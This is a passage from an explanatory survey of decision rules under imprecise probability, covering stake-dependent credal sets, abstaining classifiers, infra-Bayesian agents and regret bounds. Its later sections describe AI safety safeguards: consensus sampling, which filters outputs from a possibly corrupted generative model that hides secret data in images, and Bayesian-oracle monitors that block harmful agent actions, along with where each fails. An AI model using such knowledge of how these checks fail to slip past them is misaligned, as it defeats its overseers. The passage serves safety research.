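For each decision, the agent uses the set that suits the stakes, and higher stakes call for a larger set. Hill calls the function that matches decisions to sets her cautiousness coefficient. She can then apply any rule for credal sets. Under Gamma-maximin, for example, an option f has the value

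min Eₚ[u(f)] over all p in D(f),

where D(f) is the set that suits the stakes of f. Ordinary Gamma-maximin uses the same set every time.

An example in Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, shows the effect. An urn contains black and white balls in an unknown proportion. The agent has seen fifteen draws, with each ball put back afterwards, and nine were black. She can take a bet on black that breaks even if 40% of the balls are black. Suppose it wins 6 on black and loses 4 on white, so that its expected utility is 10b − 4 if the chance of black is b. Another bet has the same form, but its payoffs are 100,000 times as large. Both bets are good if more than 40% of the balls are black. Let her credal sets be as follows:

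| Stakes | Chance of black in the set | Lowest value of the small bet | Lowest value of the large bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 to 0.76 | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| High | 0.30 to 0.85 | −1 | −100,000 |

For the small bet she uses the set for low stakes, on which the bet is worth at least 0.2, so she takes it. For the large bet she uses the set for high stakes, on which her expected loss could be 100,000. Under Gamma-maximin she declines, and under the unanimity rule neither option ranks above the other. She can therefore rely on the claim that more than 40% of the balls are black for the small bet but not for the large one.

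Hill compares this to significance levels in statistics. If exactly 40% of the balls were black, nine or more black draws in fifteen would still happen 9.5% of the time. A test at the 10% level would therefore reject 40%, but a test at the 5% level would not, and it seems reasonable to require a stricter test when more is at stake. Kyburg also tied the standard for accepting a proposition to the agent's decisions, but his threshold depends on the ratio of what she risks to what she could gain. That ratio is the same for both bets, so his rule would treat them alike.

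A Bayesian must take both bets or neither, since the payoffs are already in units of utility. She could object that the example is appealing because people ordinarily dislike risk, which the utilities should already reflect. One could test this by also offering the large bet on an urn known to contain 42% black balls. Suppose someone takes that bet but, on the urn she has only sampled, takes the small bet and refuses the large one. Hill's proposal can explain these choices, but neither dislike of risk nor Gamma-maximin with a single fixed credal set can.

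Hill's approach also helps with two earlier complaints about Gamma-maximin. The first is that the rule seems too cautious if it requires the same wide set for a $1 bet as for a $1 billion bet. Hill's agent can use a narrower set for the smaller bet. The second is that an agent's set under the ordinary rule reflects both her beliefs and her attitude to uncertainty. Hill separates the two. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same nested sets for an urn they know nothing about, and each considers a $1 billion bet. Ann uses the set in which the chance of black ranges from 0 to 1, while Bob uses the one in which it ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. They have the same beliefs, but Ann requires more confidence for such a decision. In public policy, experts could then supply the nested sets, and elected officials could decide how much confidence each decision needs.

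The proposal also has drawbacks. The small bet is equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the large one, so independence would require the agent to take both or neither. Hill keeps independence only where the agent has a preference between the options, and he weakens transitivity in a similar way. The agent might accept the small bet, then a second copy of it, and so on, because each adds little to what she already has at stake. After 100,000 steps, she would hold the large bet that she was unwilling to take all at once. She can avoid this by judging the series as a whole, but only if she expects it.

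The unanimity rule also ranks the fewest options when the stakes are highest, because the set is widest then. Hill describes two ways of choosing when the rule leaves the agent without a preference. She can rely only on beliefs she holds with enough confidence, like a government that bases its climate policy on scientific certainties and ignores less established opinions. Or she can use all her beliefs, including hunches, like an entrepreneur who trusts a gut feeling. Using hunches lets her decide, but it gives up the extra caution in the high-stakes cases that seemed to need it.

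### Assertions that depend on the stakes

Hill's proposal is about decisions, but one could extend it to assertions by letting an agent assert whatever holds on every model in the set that suits the stakes. The statistician could then tell a quiz host that most people have jobs, but could not say the same to a minister deciding whether to close a training programme. Her evidence is the same in both conversations. Many people would object that what the evidence supports cannot depend on the stakes.

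There is also a practical difficulty, because a published report has many readers and its author rarely knows what they will use it for. Someone with little at stake may repeat a claim to someone with a great deal at stake, who has no way of knowing that it met only the lower standard.

A defender of the extension can answer the first complaint by saying that the stakes change only how confident the agent must be before relying on a claim, not the nested sets or her confidence in each claim. This seems right for action. A person may reasonably trust her memory of a train time when meeting a friend but check the timetable before an important interview, even though she is equally sure of the time in both cases. Assertion is different because the listener hears only the claim, not the standard the speaker applied.

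The statistician can avoid the difficulty by telling both the quiz host and the minister that most people have jobs if at least 27% of those who did not reply have jobs. This statement is true in every model in her largest set, so it meets the strictest standard, and each listener can judge whether the assumption is safe enough. The climate panel does something similar when it labels its findings with terms such as "medium confidence" and "high confidence".

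When a speaker has room only for a plain statement, as in a headline, she could use the set of models that suits the reader with the most at stake. This protects the minister, but it denies other readers a claim that would have been good enough for them.

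## Learning systems that abstain or assume the worst

A statistician can state in a report the assumption that her claim depends on, but a program that labels images or predicts breakdowns usually gives only an answer. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance when it should abstain.

### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

The simplest cautious learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a definite answer to every question. It discards any hypothesis that contradicts an example it has seen. If all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer to a new question, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise, it abstains. As long as one hypothesis on the list is correct, the learner never gives a wrong answer, because it never discards that hypothesis and only gives answers that match it.

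Suppose a type of component fails above some temperature limit between 0 and 100 degrees. So far, the hottest component to survive was at 40 degrees and the coolest to fail was at 52. The limit must lie between these two temperatures, so the learner predicts survival up to 40 degrees, predicts failure from 52, and abstains in between. If new cases are spread evenly from 0 to 100 degrees, it answers 88% of them, and this share is called its coverage.

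The system could answer more often if it accepted less than full agreement. The table gives errors as shares of all cases, and the average treats every limit between 40 and 52 as equally likely.

| Hypotheses that must agree | Coverage | Average error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 90.4% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 75% | 94% | 0.75% | 3% |
| More than half | 100% | 3% | 6% |

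More data would let the learner answer more cases without adding errors. After 99 examples at random temperatures, the gap would average about 2 degrees, so all the hypotheses would agree on about 98% of cases and the learner could answer those.

In the 1950s, C. K. Chow studied classifiers that can refuse to answer, and in the 1970s Tom Mitchell named the set of hypotheses consistent with the data the version space. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed how coverage grows with the number of random examples, in a field now called selective classification. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh's "knows what it knows" framework (2008) covers questions that arrive in any order, even one chosen by an opponent. The learner may say "I don't know" a limited number of times, and sees the right answer after each. With N hypotheses, it needs to abstain at most N − 1 times, because it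 abstains only when the hypotheses disagree, and the right answer then eliminates at least one of them.

With infinitely many hypotheses, the learner may never be able to answer. Suppose each hypothesis is a straight line that separates "yes" points from "no" points, and all the examples so far are "no" points on a circle. For any new point on the circle, some line separates it from all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that fits the examples can therefore always label the new point "yes", so the learner abstains every time.

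The guarantee also fails if no hypothesis on the list fits the facts. Say the true limit is 50 degrees, but one component fails at 45 because of a manufacturing fault. The learner then discards the correct limit and confidently predicts that a sound component will fail at 47.

### Consensus sampling

Programs that write text or draw pictures have so many possible outputs that two of them will almost never produce the same one. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare probabilities instead of answers. For a given prompt, a generative model is a probability function over possible outputs. Suppose someone has k of these models and believes that at least s of them are safe, but does not know which. The procedure is:

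1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Find the probability that each model gives this output. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to this ratio. Otherwise start again, and abstain after R failed attempts.

With three models, two of them safe (s = 2), the procedure accepts an output with probability 0.025/0.03, or 5/6, if the models give it probabilities of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. If a corrupted model gives an output a probability of 0.9 while the others give it 0.001 and 0, the procedure accepts it about one time in 600. With s = 1, outputs appear in proportion to the smallest probability any of the models gives them, so a single bad model could make the procedure abstain every time.

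Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of harmful outputs, the chance of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The bound holds even if nobody can define or recognise the harmful outputs, which matters because some hidden messages and planted security flaws are provably undetectable from the output alone.

The abstention rate depends on how far the safe models overlap. To measure the overlap of two models, take the smaller of their probabilities for each output and add these up. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the procedure abstains with probability at most 0.9 to the power R. If the safe models have an average risk of one in a million, the bounds are:

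| Attempts allowed (R) | Risk at most | Abstention at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 90% |
| 10 | 10 in a million | 35% |
| 50 | 50 in a million | 0.5% |

Kalai and colleagues also ran a small test with images. Two sources drew ordinary pictures, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each one. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no pictures with hidden numbers on 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the two safe sources were the same image model and so overlapped completely.

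Separately trained language models may overlap very little, even when all of them are harmless, and the procedure would then almost always abstain. Overlap is more likely for yes-or-no questions and short factual answers. The method also doesn't help when most of the models share a fault, such as a weakness to the same trick prompt. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes recording acceptance probabilities after failed attempts to identify which models are unsafe to sample from on a particular task.

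### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An agent can rarely list a correct hypothesis about the world, because the world contains things more complicated than the agent, including other agents. Suppose an agent can bet at even odds on each bit in a sequence. The even-numbered bits are all 0. A rival program produces the odd-numbered bits by working out the agent's forecast and outputting the opposite. An agent that always acts on its best guess will lose every bet on the odd-numbered bits, however much data it has.

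Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for such cases. Kosoy explains it with a similar sequence in an interview on the podcast AXRP. A hypothesis is a credal set instead of a single model. The hypothesis "the even bits are 0" is the set of all models in which the even bits are 0, with no restriction on the odd bits. The agent judges each plan by its worst case in this set, so it bets on the even bits and declines to bet on the odd ones.

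The agent has many hypotheses of this kind and gives each a prior weight, as a Bayesian would. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ, and Cᵢ(π) is its credal set when the agent follows plan π, the agent chooses the π that maximises

Σ wᵢ × min Eₚ[u], with each minimum over p in Cᵢ(π).

This reduces to ordinary Bayesianism if every credal set contains one model, and to Gamma-maximin if there is only one hypothesis. The weights let the agent learn where a single wide set might leave it with belief inertia, so in the long run it is pessimistic only about what it cannot learn. For example, if the odd bits followed a simple pattern and one of the hypotheses described it, the agent would come to rely on that hypothesis and bet on the odd bits too.

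Kosoy points out that if the agent updates every model in a set separately, it may abandon a plan it made earlier. This happened to the agent who would pay not to learn which of two urns her marble came from. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent still counts what its plan would have earned from them, as a fixed amount for each model.

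In that case, where the bet gains 3 on black and loses 1 on white, let b be the share of black marbles in the first urn and 1 − b the share in the second. When the agent learns that the coin picked the first urn, its options are worth

bet: ½(4b − 1) + ½(3 − 4b) = 1
decline: 0 + ½(3 − 4b), which could be as low as −½.

The second term in each line is what betting would have earned if the coin had picked the second urn. With that term included, the agent bets as it planned to and has no reason to pay to avoid information. The drawback is that its choice about the first urn depends on what would have happened with the second, which many people would consider irrelevant once the coin has picked the first.

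Aryal and colleagues also built the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices. In an environment where some of the uncertainty had no probabilities, it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents.

### What the agent can guarantee

The theory's guarantees concern regret over many rounds. In each round the agent picks an option, and an opponent then picks any probability function that the true hypothesis allows for that option. The agent sees the outcome and receives its payoff. It knows the list of hypotheses but not which is true. Let V be the highest lower expectation that any option has on the true hypothesis. Over T rounds,

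regret = T × V − expected total payoff.

Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.45 or play a machine that pays 1 or nothing. Under a broad hypothesis, the machine's chance of paying can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 in each round, so V is 0.45. If the chance is always 0.7, an agent that always takes the sure payment has no regret under this hypothesis, even though it gives up an average of 0.25 a round.

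A narrower hypothesis, that the chance is between 0.65 and 0.75, is also true, and its V is 0.65. If it is added to the list, an agent with low regret on every listed hypothesis must earn an average of nearly 0.65 or more. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that such an agent always does about as well as its most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or better. Unlike adding models to a credal set, adding hypotheses to the list can raise what the agent is guaranteed to earn, although the agent may take longer to learn.

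Kosoy (2024) introduced this kind of regret in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* and proved the first bounds on it. For a large class of problems with linear constraints, the bound grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret per round to a tenth. Appel and Kosoy reduced the bound for problems with many dimensions. They also achieved √T growth, up to logarithmic factors, for robust Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, where the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). However, their algorithm can take far too long to run.

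*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) has the newest result. For one class of linear problems, it gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows as √T, again up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can achieve slower growth than √T in the worst case.

In a simpler version of the algorithm, the agent starts with a small set of average outcomes that it considers possible for each option. It plays the option with the best worst case in this set for a block of rounds. If the average outcome in the block falls outside the set, the agent enlarges the set to include that average. It is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and assumes the worst only within that hypothesis. It needs few enlargements, because each one increases the set's volume by a constant factor. This version has regret of about T^(2/3). GPT-6 Astra, working from Kosoy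 and Pathak's notes, improved this to √T by ending a block as soon as the outcomes stray too far from the set.

Small changes make the problem intractable. If the possible outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, finding the best option is NP-hard even when the true hypothesis is known, so probably no fast algorithm exists.

### The meteor objection

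An agent that assumes the worst might seem bound to worry about a meteor that could kill it at any moment. Suppose it can either work or spend the day saying goodbye to friends:

| Option | Ordinary day | Meteor strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Say goodbye | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If both possibilities belong to a single credal set, the lower expectation is 0 for working and 0.2 for saying goodbye, so the agent says goodbye every day. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead treat the meteor as a separate hypothesis with a weight of, say, 5%. Working is then worth 0.95 and saying goodbye about 0.22, so the agent works.

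If nothing the agent does matters once the meteor strikes, the meteor hypothesis doesn't affect its choice, because it adds the same amount to the value of every option. Hypotheses on which anything might happen don't affect the choice either, because their worst case is equally bad whatever the agent does. The agent therefore plans for the other hypotheses.

A hypothesis still affects the agent's choice if a few things matter under it. Suppose a phone call home lowers utility by 0.01 on an ordinary day and raises it by 0.5 if the meteor strikes. The agent makes the call if the meteor's weight is above about 2%. That seems reasonable, and a Bayesian would do the same. But under another hypothesis, an unseen enemy will destroy everything unless the agent performs some strange ritual. If the loss is large enough, even a small weight can make the agent perform it. If several such hypotheses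 require different rituals, the one it performs depends on their weights.

The agent is only as sensible as its prior, and many people adopt credal sets because they have no good grounds for choosing one. When the agent makes a choice repeatedly, the prior's weights matter less over time, since an agent with low regret on every hypothesis will do well whichever of them is true. This is little help with a one-time event such as a meteor strike.

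### Why the worst case, and what it rules out

Kosoy uses the worst case mainly because it gives a guarantee. If the true environment fits one of the hypotheses and the agent can learn that hypothesis, the agent will eventually earn at least the reward that hypothesis guarantees. Assuming the best case would give no similar guarantee.

Kosoy has also asked which other rules an agent could learn to follow. A rule is learnable if, as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, the agent can do nearly as well by the rule's own standard as if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. The worst-case rule is learnable for some natural classes of hypotheses, but a rule that adds the worst case for one payoff to the worst case for another is not learnable in general. Hurwicz's average of the worst and best cases is also learnable, as are rules that never count extra possibilities against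 an option, which amount to assuming that nature favors the agent. Kosoy leaves open whether any other rules are learnable. If none are, this would be a new kind of argument for worst-case rules, though preferring them to Hurwicz's criterion would still require another reason.

A different limit applies to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of the theory in which the agent has no special place in the world. The agent's payoff depends on which computations the universe runs, and a person's experience counts as a computation. In the original version, running more computations could never lower the payoff, a constraint Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle.

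Suppose an agent cares only about whether it experiences a red room and whether it experiences a green one. It must then rank experiencing neither as the worst outcome and experiencing both as the best, so it can't prefer experiencing nothing to experiencing the red room, however unpleasant that room is. More generally, the agent must regard the end of the universe as the worst possible outcome and can never regard creating another world as bad, even if that world is full of suffering, though few people have such values.

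The restriction comes from how the theory determines which computations a physical world runs. For every possibility it allows, it also allows others in which more computations run, including one in which they all do. An agent that assumes the worst would therefore have to suppose that any computation it dislikes is running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes the restriction with a new definition that starts only from the possibilities with no unnecessary computations. The agent can then count some experiences as worse than nothing.

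### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Regret bounds of this kind assume that an agent learning from experience can always recover from its mistakes, either because each round or episode starts afresh or because the agent can return to its earlier state. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) instead describes an agent for a world in which some mistakes are permanent.

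Cohen and Hutter's agent assigns probabilities to a list of precise models and updates them by conditioning. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability passes a chosen level, then picks the plan with the highest lower expectation over this set. Since such an agent would rarely try anything new, it can hand control to a mentor, such as a person. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. It also eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and asks for help less and less often.

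This result requires the true model to be on the list, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent needs only a true partial description. However, infra-Bayesian regret bounds do not protect against a fatal first mistake. The two guarantees address different problems, but the approaches might be combined, since both use the worst case over a set.

Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use a similar set to decide whether to block a single action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives upper limits on the probability that an action will cause harm. One of them is the highest probability of harm on any theory in a set of the most plausible ones, chosen so that it very probably includes the true theory. Suppose there are four theories:

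| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 8% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is about 3.5%, so a safety rule that allowed up to 5% would allow the action. If the set must cover at least 95% of the probability, it contains the first three theories and the upper bound on harm is 20%, so the rule blocks the action. If it must cover only 85%, it contains the first two and the bound is 0.2%, which is much less cautious than using the average. At 99%, it contains all four theories and the bound is 90%.

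In 2025, Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It would also estimate the harm from other AI systems' actions and block the dangerous ones. This safeguard would help only if the true theory were among those the system considered and the system could recognise harm when a theory predicted it. Consensus sampling doesn't require either condition, but it needs several safe models that would often produce the same output.
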